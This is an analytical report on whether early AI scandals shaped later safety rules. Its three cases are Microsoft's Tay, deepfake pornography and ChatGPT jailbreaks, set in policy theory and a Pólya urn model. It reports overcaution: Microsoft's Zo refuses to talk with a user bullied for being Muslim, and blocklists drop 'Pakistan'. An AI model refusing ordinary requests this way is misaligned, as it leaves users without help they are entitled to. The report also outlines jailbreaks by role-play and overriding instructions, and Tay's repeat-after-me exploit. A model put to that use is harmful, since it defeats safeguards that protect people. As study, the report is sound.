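# How a technology's first notorious misuse shapes its safety rules

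## The question, the main cases and four tests

Some technologies become widely known through an early, widely reported misuse or failure, which this report calls the technology's first notorious use. It is the event people remember, though earlier misuses may have gone unnoticed. Three such events stand out in artificial intelligence: the racist tweets of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, the pornographic face-swap videos that gave "deepfakes" their name in 2017, and the tricks people used from late 2022 to get around ChatGPT's refusals.

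Companies and legislators now have rules that touch on all of these scandals, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the scandals produced the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits harassment, non-consensual intimate content and circumventing the company's safeguards, so a reader can match a clause to each scandal. But it also prohibits real-money gambling, academic cheating, spam and automating high-stakes decisions without human review. OpenAI's staff could have written this list by trying to think of every possible harm, with no particular scandal in mind.

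This report asks whether an early scandal set the rules that followed, and whether those rules were any good. These are separate questions, because a rule can be excellent or useless whether or not a scandal prompted it. "Rules" can mean safety norms or safeguards. A safety norm is a settled expectation about what a product must prevent, and it may exist in law, in company policy or only in practice. A safeguard is a concrete measure meant to prevent a harm, such as a filter, a usage rule or a legal duty to remove content. Both questions come from a worry about fixation, a pattern in which safeguards keep targeting the first notorious use while harms of similar or greater size get little attention.

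### Three events of different kinds

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Users provoked it into posting abuse, and by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) fairly described Tay as a research project that had gone awry. Although users provoked the abuse, Tay was a product failure because the company's own product published the words under its own name.

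Deepfake pornography does harm when the software works as its users intend, not when it fails, and the people harmed are usually not the users. Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began to post videos in which software had put the faces of celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers. Samantha Cole reported the story that December for Motherboard, a technology site. She later recalled in Vice that by mid-January 2018 people on Reddit had built an easy application for making such videos, and that wide coverage and panic followed.

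A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *Incident 420* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, has the same date. It covers users who got past the chatbot's filters by putting overriding instructions in their prompts or by having it play a character. Jailbreaking is a technique, and how much harm it does depends on what the user wants, which may be instructions for a weapon or a rude poem.

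These cases differ in kind, which matters for the rest of this report. Microsoft could fix or withdraw Tay, but no single company can withdraw deepfakes, because many people have the tools. Judging whether a safeguard against jailbreaks works also requires specifying which harm the jailbreak would have led to.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Much of the argument depends on refusals. To produce them, developers start with a written policy on what users may and may not do. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's policy then feeds into training its Claude models, testing them before release, and monitoring them afterwards.

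Training is the main safeguard inside the model. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these. Staff then took a message the model had written, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to earn higher scores. If trainers rank a polite refusal above a compliant answer to a dangerous request, the chatbot learns to refuse similar requests.

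Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a fixed boundary. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that small changes in wording could change the answer and that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, refusal training depends on the intent that a prompt reveals, so it works against openly malicious requests but can fail when a user hides the purpose inside an innocent-looking question. The paper proposes judging the safety of the answer instead, so that the model gives whatever help it safely can. A model can also make the opposite error, called over-refusal, by turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

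Filters are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. The crudest is a blocklist of words, topics or labels that the system refuses to handle in any context. Most chatbot developers now use classifiers, models trained to recognise a category of forbidden content. OpenAI had one in place on the day it released ChatGPT and said it expected the filter to miss some bad content and block some good content. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation. When one detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, or warn the user and, in severe cases, close the account.

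None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers stack them, hoping one will catch what another misses. They all depend on the developer still controlling the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its protections, which limits what company safeguards can do about deepfakes in particular.

### Four tests

TRACE and ORDER are tests of cause. FIT and NEGLECT are tests of quality.

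A rule meets TRACE if the people who made it cite the event in a law's preamble, a sponsor's speech or a company's announcement. This test is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. A legislator who has wanted a bill for years may mention a famous case because it persuades colleagues, and companies often give no reasons. OpenAI publishes a log of changes to its usage policies. The entry for 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out, records that the company merged two sets of rules and gave more specific guidance on industries it considered high-risk, but it doesn't mention jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may have played no part, or the company may have left its motives out of the log.

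ORDER requires that the rule came after the event and would not have come anyway. Dates can settle the first part. OpenAI's log of policy changes goes back to February 2021, and OpenAI described both the refusal training and the external filter in the post that launched ChatGPT. Public jailbreaks of ChatGPT therefore cannot be the reason it refuses things. At most, they can explain what the company added or tightened later.

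The second part is harder because nobody can rerun history without the scandal. A partial substitute is to check whether a company with no scandal of its own adopted the same rule at about the same time, whether a draft was already circulating, or whether an older rule already covered the harm. Virginia is an example of the last, since it widened an existing ban on nonconsensual pornography to include deepfakes (Tech Brew, 2019). The notorious videos may well explain why the state widened the ban, but the norm against nonconsensual pornography already existed.

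A safeguard passes FIT if it reduces the harm that prompted it. It is well targeted if it does so without unreasonably restricting legitimate use, so over-refusal counts against its targeting. Some measures obviously fail. A label that marks a video as AI-generated may help a viewer who would otherwise be deceived, but it does little for a woman whose face is in a pornographic video, because viewers often know the video is fake and it humiliates her anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by a large international group, makes the same point about child sexual abuse material.

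Most safeguards need measurement, but little has been done. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work outside the laboratory, partly because developers change their models too quickly for anyone to study them under realistic conditions. A filter that blocks nearly every attempt in a test may also solve the problem for the company that uses it without preventing the harm, because determined users may switch to a product without a filter.

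NEGLECT is met when harms of comparable size have received less than their share of attention. Showing this requires a list of the harms, a measure of their size and a measure of the attention each received, all of which are open to dispute. A harm's size depends on more than its frequency, so help with a biological weapon could deserve a great deal of attention even if hardly anyone ever asked for it. For a finding of fixation, the neglect must also persist, and the first notorious use must be what keeps drawing attention away. A rule can therefore meet TRACE, ORDER and FIT, and do real good, while belonging to a wider pattern of fixation.

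### The rival account

A simpler explanation for rules that follow the first notorious use is that a technology may become notorious for a harm because that harm is what people most often do with it. Legislators and companies who concentrate on it are then responding to how people use the technology, and the scandal is only how they learned of it.

Deepfakes are the best case for this view. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos on the open web, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that 96 percent were pornographic at both counts, and that every pornographic video the company found showed a woman. Many commentators at the time were more worried about faked politicians. Vice concluded from the audit that the technology was still being used for its original purpose,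 harassing women. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a 2026 article on altered images spreading on the social network X, still treats that as the main use. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2.2 percent said that someone had made fake or otherwise non-consensual intimate images of them.

This is strong evidence that the early attention to deepfake pornography was not a mistake, but weaker evidence about other misuses. Deeptrace drew only on English-language sources and counted videos on the open web, where people post pornography to be seen. Its count would miss a phone call to someone's mother in a cloned voice, which leaves no video. It would also miss a faked executive on a private call with the finance department, though the *International AI Safety Report* records cases in which such calls cost companies millions.

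Catalogues of reported incidents give a different ranking. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. It puts 22 under scams and consumer fraud, the largest group, and 11 under sexual abuse and intimate images. The roundup for May to July covers 148 new incidents, with 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, 12 under sexual imagery and 11 under chatbots and self-harm, dangerous advice or violence. In MIT's tracker, fraud, scams and "targeted manipulation" also make up the vast majority of incidents that malicious actors caused, though that broad heading covers several harms.

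These figures do not measure harm, as Atherton says explicitly. If they did, the rival account would have trouble explaining any policy that still put sexual imagery first. The groupings are editorial, and some clusters reflect what was being researched at the time. The summer batch, for example, has many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched the Kosovo press. Victims of fraud and of sexual abuse both have reasons to keep quiet, and no one knows which group does so more. The database also depends mostly on news reports, so if a famous scandal has taught journalists to look for one kind of harm, the count will reflect the same attention that NEGLECT is supposed to assess.

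Tracking rules and harms over time separates the two accounts better than a single count taken soon after the scandal, like Deeptrace's, which fits both equally well. If attention follows the most common harm, the rules should shift as the harms shift, perhaps with a delay, but if there is fixation, the rules should stay the same.

The rival account also needs restating for the other two cases. A jailbreak cannot be the most common harm, because it is a means of causing harm. For Tay, the claim would have to be that offensive speech was the main problem with chatbots in 2016, and no audit like Deeptrace's exists to settle that.

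### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory can explain why an early event's effects might last or fade, and so suggest what to look for, but it cannot show that the effects occurred. Case histories rely on dated documents and help mainly with TRACE and ORDER. They are prone to selection bias. People remember Tay and deepfakes partly because rules followed, and a scandal that changed nothing is less likely to be studied. Older technologies help somewhat, since their records are long enough to show whether early rules lasted.

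Counts of laws, policies and incidents are the main evidence on NEGLECT. They cover far more ground than any case history, but they count a sweeping statute and a minor amendment equally and don't show motive. Experiments on the safeguards themselves bear on FIT. A researcher can send the same prompts to a model with and without a filter and compare the results. This is about the cleanest evidence in the field, but the prompts come from the researcher, not from the people who do the harm.

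## Theory: why an early scandal might have lasting effects, and why it might not

For an early scandal to shape safety rules for years, it has to lead to a rule that outlasts public interest in the scandal. A scandal can easily lead to a rule that doesn't last. Political scientists have well-developed theories of how an event leads to a rule, while the main ideas about why a rule would last come from economics and the sociology of organisations.

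### How an event leads to a rule

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing action, perhaps after a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, mostly out of public view. The politics stream contains the national mood, pressure groups and whoever is in office. New policy becomes likely when the three streams meet in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and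 Zahariadis note is often brief.

Public attention can move to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) therefore suggest that specialists may need to have solutions ready before attention arrives, and add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. If so, an AI scandal should produce speeches and hearings but few rules when no workable remedy is ready. The theory also suggests that some harms may lack rules, whether or not there has been a scandal, because nobody has yet worked out what the rules would be.

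Kingdon's theory doesn't specify which events will open a window. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible, harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Anyone could see the damage from the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were invisible, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised.

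By this reasoning, a scandal should lead to law when it has identifiable victims and little organised opposition. Deepfake pornography fits that description. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot print dangerous instructions that nobody uses has no victim and is closer to Three Mile Island. Tay's tweets were visible, but Microsoft could end the episode by withdrawing the chatbot, which left legislators little to do. These analogies are loose, and according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey, focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy domains. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that US federal AI documents paid little attention to focusing events about social and ethical concerns.

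Attention to an event sometimes grows out of proportion to the harm. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a mechanism for this. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. After a vivid event, examples come easily. People who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe, which is reasonable for each of them. Others voice a concern they don't really feel because they want approval or fear looking callous. Every such statement makes the danger easier for the next person to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call the activists, firms or officials who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

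People who think the press is overreacting meet fewer and fewer others who agree. They start to wonder whether they have missed something, and eventually join in or keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a policy can survive after scientists have discredited the belief behind it, because anyone who speaks up suffers socially and has little hope of changing the discussion alone. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. In their view, scientists had long since concluded that the alleged health hazards were essentially unfounded, yet fear of abandoned waste dumps persisted. Other researchers dispute that reading of the health evidence, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

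Something similar could happen at an AI company. A researcher thinks a blocklist of offensive words stops too many harmless requests, but says nothing because objecting might sound like defending racism. Colleagues take the silence for agreement. Another company copies the blocklist, assuming the first company tested it. If safeguards spread this way, staff would express more doubt in an anonymous survey than they do in public, and companies would adopt safeguards whether or not anyone had evidence that they work.

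Cascades could also lead to neglect of other risks, because people tend to consider risks one at a time. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that US regulations on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while regulations on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling had already challenged such figures, and such a gap doesn't prove there was a cascade, since people may reasonably find some risks less acceptable than others. Kuran and Sunstein also don't think cascades are always harmful. Some serious problems stay hidden because everyone affected is afraid to raise them, and a campaign can get people to speak up. Alarm about deepfake pornography could have spread as a cascade and still have been about a problem that deserved attention.

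### Why the rule might stay

Path dependence is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely, so the order of events affects the outcome. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but each side becomes a better choice as more drivers use it, and once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. A dog running into the road could determine which side that is. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small reward for switching wouldn't persuade individual drivers to change.

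Arthur's result depends on increasing returns, where an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Where returns diminish, as they do for a power source that runs out of good sites, early chance events average out and the options share the market. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

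Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the argument to political institutions. Pierson rejects the loose use of "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, since an early event may just as well provoke a reaction in the opposite direction. What the term should mean, in Pierson's view, is that the cost of switching to an alternative rises over time. Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI safeguards:

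- **Set-up costs.** A company pays heavily for the labelled data and staff behind its first classifier for sexual images, but much less to extend it to the next product.
- **Learning.** Engineers get better at building the kinds of filter they already run.
- **Coordination.** Companies that use the same categories of harm can share test sets and lists of known material.
- **Expectations.** A company that expects regulators to ask about a certain harm prepares for that harm, and regulators then find it easy to ask about.

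The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that avoidable mistakes often get locked in. They argue that if a better option exists, somebody can usually profit by investing in it early. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for markets but much less for politics, where competition does little to remove bad rules, politicians have short time horizons, and constitutions deliberately make laws hard to change. AI companies fall somewhere between the two. A company whose chatbot refuses too much loses customers to a rival. Legislatures don't face quite that pressure, so lock-in should be stronger in statutes than in company policies.

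Sociologists have another explanation for persistence, which doesn't need increasing returns. In a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations take their form from the conditions at their founding and often keep it long afterwards. Researchers call this process imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it more strictly as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a great deal. A safety team might keep looking for the harm it was hired to prevent because its job titles, training material and habits all date from when it was hired.

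Unlike path dependence, imprinting predicts that a company founded just after a scandal will still give the harm involved more weight than one founded several years later, even if the two now sell similar products to similar customers. Staff who move between AI companies may blur this difference by taking their habits with them.

*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which applies to any early rule, with or without a scandal. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of ordinary life, and changing it is slow and expensive. A first scandal tends to come while the technology is still easy to change, so regulators have a good reason to act on it, but it may be almost the only evidence they have. The dilemma implies that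 early rulemakers will know little, not that their rules will target the wrong harm. Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A company can rewrite its usage policy, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The urn

Pierson illustrates path dependence with the Pólya urn, a simple model that can be solved exactly. Suppose each ball is a unit of safety effort, such as a rule or a month of an engineer's time. Red balls are effort against the first notorious use, and blue balls are effort against every other harm. The urn starts with one of each. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red's share of the balls eventually settles near a fixed value, and before the first draw, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

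If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises red's share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. Red's expected share after that draw is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as before it. This holds at every later step, so red's expected long-run share is 2/3.

When an urn holds r red balls and one blue ball, the chance that red's long-run share falls below a fraction x is x to the power r. With two red balls, the chance that red ends below half is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. One early accident therefore gives red a clear advantage, with a 3/4 chance of ending above half, but blue can still come out ahead.

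Now suppose the first event is a scandal so large that it adds five red balls instead of one, while every later event still adds one ball. With six red balls and one blue, red's expected long-run share is 6/7, or about 86 percent. The chance that red's long-run share exceeds half is 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64, or about 98 percent.

A large event that comes late has much less effect. If the urn holds 68 red balls and 34 blue after 100 draws, and a new scandal about some other harm adds five blue balls, red's share falls only from 67 to 64 percent. Bringing the urn back to an even split would take 34 blue balls at once.

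These results rest on strong assumptions. Balls never leave the urn, although real laws expire and companies retire old filters. More importantly, the colour of each new ball depends only on the balls already there, not on how much harm each misuse is doing. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) describes urns with different rules for adding balls. In one, nobody adds any balls, and the first draw has no effect on later ones. In another, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the shares return to half and half whatever happened at the start. Safety work would resemble the second urn if every project on offensive speech led colleagues to demand one on fraud.

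A milder change also breaks the lock-in. Suppose that one decision in ten ignores the urn and follows evidence about current harms, and that this evidence supports a 20 percent share for red. In the long run, red's share will settle at 20 percent regardless of the first event. But the expected gap between red's share and 20 percent halves only each time the number of balls grows about a thousandfold. If half of all decisions follow the evidence, the gap halves each time the number of balls quadruples. So a first scandal might have no permanent effect and still distort priorities for the whole period that matters if few decisions follow the evidence.

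Pierson thinks the urn shows that sequence is crucial. Page also disagrees with him about this, pointing out that in the basic urn only the number of draws of each colour matters, not their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. Early draws do have more influence in one sense, because the urn is small at the start. Forcing the first draw to be red raises red's expected share from 50 to 67 percent, while forcing the tenth raises it only to 54. The five-ball version does treat the first scandal as special, but only by assumption. Cascades and imprinting are possible reasons to think the assumption is true.

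Another of Page's arguments bears on NEGLECT. Page argues that increasing returns are not enough to produce path dependence, which comes in large part from constraints that make one choice exclude another. A company with a fixed safety budget has to take engineers off fraud to put more on sexual imagery. If each scandal instead brings in new money, the first one can have a lasting effect without taking resources from work on other harms.

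### Reasons to expect a weak or brief effect

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to many social problems follows a cycle. Specialists usually know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. Once people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they lose interest and turn to a newer problem. Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt a minority and arise from arrangements that benefit many others. Deepfake pornography arguably fits this description, since the image tools used to make it also have many harmless uses.

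If Downs is right, most of the rules that a scandal prompts should appear within a few years of it. They could still last, since Downs expected agencies and programmes created at the height of attention to outlive it. But money and enforcement could move elsewhere while the old rules stay on the books, and a count of statutes would miss that change.

Kingdon's theory suggests another kind of weak effect, in which the scandal determines when a rule arrives but has little influence on its content. Supporters of a proposal that was ready beforehand may have attached it to the first suitable event, and another event would have served them as well. According to Mowl's student summary on MIT's course site, Kingdon also found that powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns. Comparing a law's final text with drafts from before the scandal would test whether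 the scandal influenced its content. If the texts are nearly the same, the law may pass TRACE, because its sponsors will cite the scandal, but it will pass ORDER only on timing.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that cascades can also collapse. Because public agreement may rest partly on opinions that people don't hold in private, even a minor shock can bring hidden doubts into the open and reverse the consensus. They give second-hand smoke as an example of fast change. Few people considered it a health hazard in the early 1970s, but most Americans did by 1999. A safeguard sustained by a cascade should therefore last for years and then disappear quickly, whereas one kept because it is expensive to replace should disappear slowly, or only when a company is rebuilding its systems for another reason.

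### Telling lock-in from a lasting harm

If most new safeguards still target the same misuse ten years after a scandal, lock-in could explain it, but so could a harm that never went away. A list of the rules in date order can't distinguish the two explanations, however long it is. A Pólya urn, in which early draws influence later ones, produces any sequence of colours with the same probability as a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. For instance, the chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is also the chance that such a coin lands heads twice in a row. The coin's tosses don't influence each other and only reflect a fixed rate, as rules would if they followed a constant level of harm.

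The evidence therefore has to come from outside the list. As with the rival account, the best test is whether rules change as harms change. New rules and new spending are better evidence than old rules, which may survive only because nobody has bothered to repeal them. If new safeguards still target the first notorious use after other harms have become greater, that suggests lock-in, but only if workable safeguards against those other harms exist.

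Comparing countries or companies with different histories would also help test whether early scandals have lasting effects. Two countries may have had different early scandals involving the same technology, or two companies may have launched similar products, one before a scandal and one after. If they face similar harms today but still have different safety priorities, early events probably had a lasting effect. If their priorities have converged, current harms are the better explanation, although companies that copy each other would also converge.

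Lock-in also implies that changing course gets harder with time. Researchers could ask safety teams how much work it would take to replace their categories of harm, and whether that amount has grown. They could also look at how companies responded to good published evidence that a safeguard didn't work. A company that kept the safeguard because its tests, contracts and staff depended on it would be a clear case of lock-in.

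If a harm becomes rare while the safeguards against it stay in place, the safeguards may be outdated, or they may be the reason the harm is rare. One way to find out is to compare how often the harm occurs on products that have the safeguards and on products that don't, such as open-weight models. This comparison is imperfect because people who want to do harm will seek out the products without safeguards.

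## Case history: the Tay chatbot and rules for offensive speech

No legislature passed a law because of Tay, and any changes the chatbot caused were inside companies and research groups. The evidence for them is therefore mostly what executives said afterwards, how the next chatbots behaved, and which problems researchers chose to test for.

### What went wrong in March 2016

Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a young American woman and to improve its small talk by learning from its users. The company had some reason to expect a quiet launch, since its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users. In its apology, Microsoft said it had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive political subjects, such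 as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014.

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours before Microsoft withdrew it. Some denied the Holocaust, and others called for concentration camps or abused women in the games industry. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In its apology, Microsoft also described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked, but didn't say what the vulnerability was.

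Several outside accounts point to a "repeat after me" function, which let a user dictate a tweet word for word. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* (2020) says it is still unclear whether Microsoft built this in or Tay learned it. Metz and Collins, in *To give AI the gift of gab*, also put most of the blame on Tay repeating what people said to it. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay parroted the trolls at first and soon made similar remarks without being goaded, because it was learning from the tweets it received.

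Microsoft could have fixed both faults without banning any subject, by removing the repeat function and stopping strangers from teaching the chatbot things it would then say to everyone else. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, already let its bots remember details within one conversation but required a human supervisor to approve anything they would retain for all users. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, later told Quartz that trolls on the message board 4chan had organised several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku, and had failed.

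Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, but it never deliberately did so. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it, and Tay posted some tweets about drugs.

### Zo and the forbidden subjects

In December 2016 Microsoft quietly released another chatbot, Zo, which also spoke like a teenage girl. It ran on messaging services including Messenger, Kik and Skype. Microsoft programmed it to avoid politics and religion.

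Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes how Zo responded to a reporter who chatted with it on and off for more than a year. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the reporter added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion, or gave some other canned refusal. It also brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah, but gave a friendly answer to a plan to go to church on Sunday. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation. Its responses to a few of the terms became milder shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment.

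The chats with Zo came from one reporter and were not a systematic count, but the paired messages are informative because they differ by only a few words. A rule meant to stop the chatbot from insulting Muslims and Jews had made it unfriendly to them. Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation and that it kept refining the boundaries.

The rule also let offensive remarks through. In 2017 Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message Zo called the Quran "very violent". When he typed only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo offered a view on bin Laden's capture. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. It said it objected to controversial answers because they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to the bot, which is a commercial reason as much as a safety one. Microsoft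 may have tightened the filter between the two articles, so they don't prove that Zo was too strict and too lax at the same time, but neither describes a safeguard that passes FIT comfortably.

Blocklists have these problems because they ignore context. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) examines wordfilter, an open-source blocklist that discards a tweet if any part of it matches a banned string. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a slur, so the filter discards tweets that name the country. Its creator, Darius Kazemi, was willing to lose "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to avoid letting slurs through. That may be a fair trade for a hobbyist's joke bot, but Schlesinger and colleagues argue that in a chatbot used by millions of people, it makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

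Schlesinger and colleagues also talked with Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. When they asked Zo what it thought, it replied "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated Indigenous people. No blocklist would have caught this, because the word is harmless in itself. It was offensive as a reply because it treated Indigenous peoples as interchangeable. The researchers would rather have developers collect many kinds of conversation about race and train chatbots on them. This takes more work than compiling a list of words and carries its own risk of producing something awful.

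The order of events only partly supports the idea that Tay shaped Microsoft's rules. Tay already had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, and Schlesinger and colleagues report that other developers of Twitter bots were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist. Blocklists were standard before the scandal, but the scandal plausibly explains why Microsoft applied them to whole religions.

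### Who gives Tay as a reason

Microsoft's leaders have openly credited Tay, so the company's AI principles pass TRACE. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, chief executive Satya Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). In February 2023 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, called it one of the "catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Both men had something to promote, and Scott was speaking three days after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, when the company needed to show that it had learned from Tay.

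The evidence linking Tay to specific committees is weaker. ITPro traces two bodies to Tay: the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory board on AI ethics, and the Office of Responsible AI, which sets and enforces policy. But the article quotes Natasha Crampton, the head of that office, at length, and she never mentions Tay. Eric Horvitz, who founded Aether with Microsoft's president Brad Smith, dates it to 2016, so the timing fits. However, its work extends far beyond chatbots. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses covers systems that could deny someone a loan, for example.

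Google had no chatbot scandal like Tay, but it published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for identifying drone targets. One principle was that AI should be "built and tested for safety". Since a different controversy led a rival to similar principles two years after Tay, Microsoft would probably have adopted some anyway, and Tay at most led it to adopt them sooner.

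Tay was one of many worries inside Google about chatbots. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some employees cited the risks of chatbots after Tay while Daniel De Freitas and colleagues were developing one called Meena. When the team asked to release it, even in a limited form, Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, they said Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. The Journal attributes Google's caution to years of controversy, including arguments over bias and the firing of an engineer who said a chatbot was sentient. Executives also feared for the search advertising business.

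Journalists have claimed more about Tay's influence than the documents support. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a January 2023 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that tech giants had been "skittish" since debacles like Tay, but nobody quoted in it mentions Tay. Two weeks later Scott gave nearly the opposite account, saying that Microsoft's work since Tay meant there was less internal resistance to launching OpenAI's technology. People have used the same event to explain why Google was slow and why Microsoft was fast. Either explanation could be true, but both are weak because the same event is used to explain opposite outcomes.

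Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, shows how much companies' responses to offensive chatbots had changed. Like Tay, it made racist remarks, but Meta left it online. Fortune (2022) reported that Joelle Pineau, a research director at Meta, called some of the replies painful but defended public demos, which had already yielded 70,000 conversations for improving the system. Users had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). That condition looks like a response to the users who provoked Tay, though anyone who had run a public chatbot might have thought of it.

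Like Zo, BlenderBot changed the subject when a user raised religion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the chatbot was boring "because it was made safe". Three months later ChatGPT would discuss religion freely, even writing a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress, and it had more than a million users within five days. Google then proposed a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews. Competition had quickly ended the safeguard of avoiding whole subjects, which had lasted about six years, but the norm that a chatbot shouldn't produce hate speech survived.

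### Tay becomes a category of harm

The best documentary link between Tay and a safeguard outside Microsoft comes from research. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, several of whom worked at Facebook, sorted the harms of chatbots into three effects:

- **Instigator (Tay) effect.** The chatbot produces harmful content itself, as Tay did.
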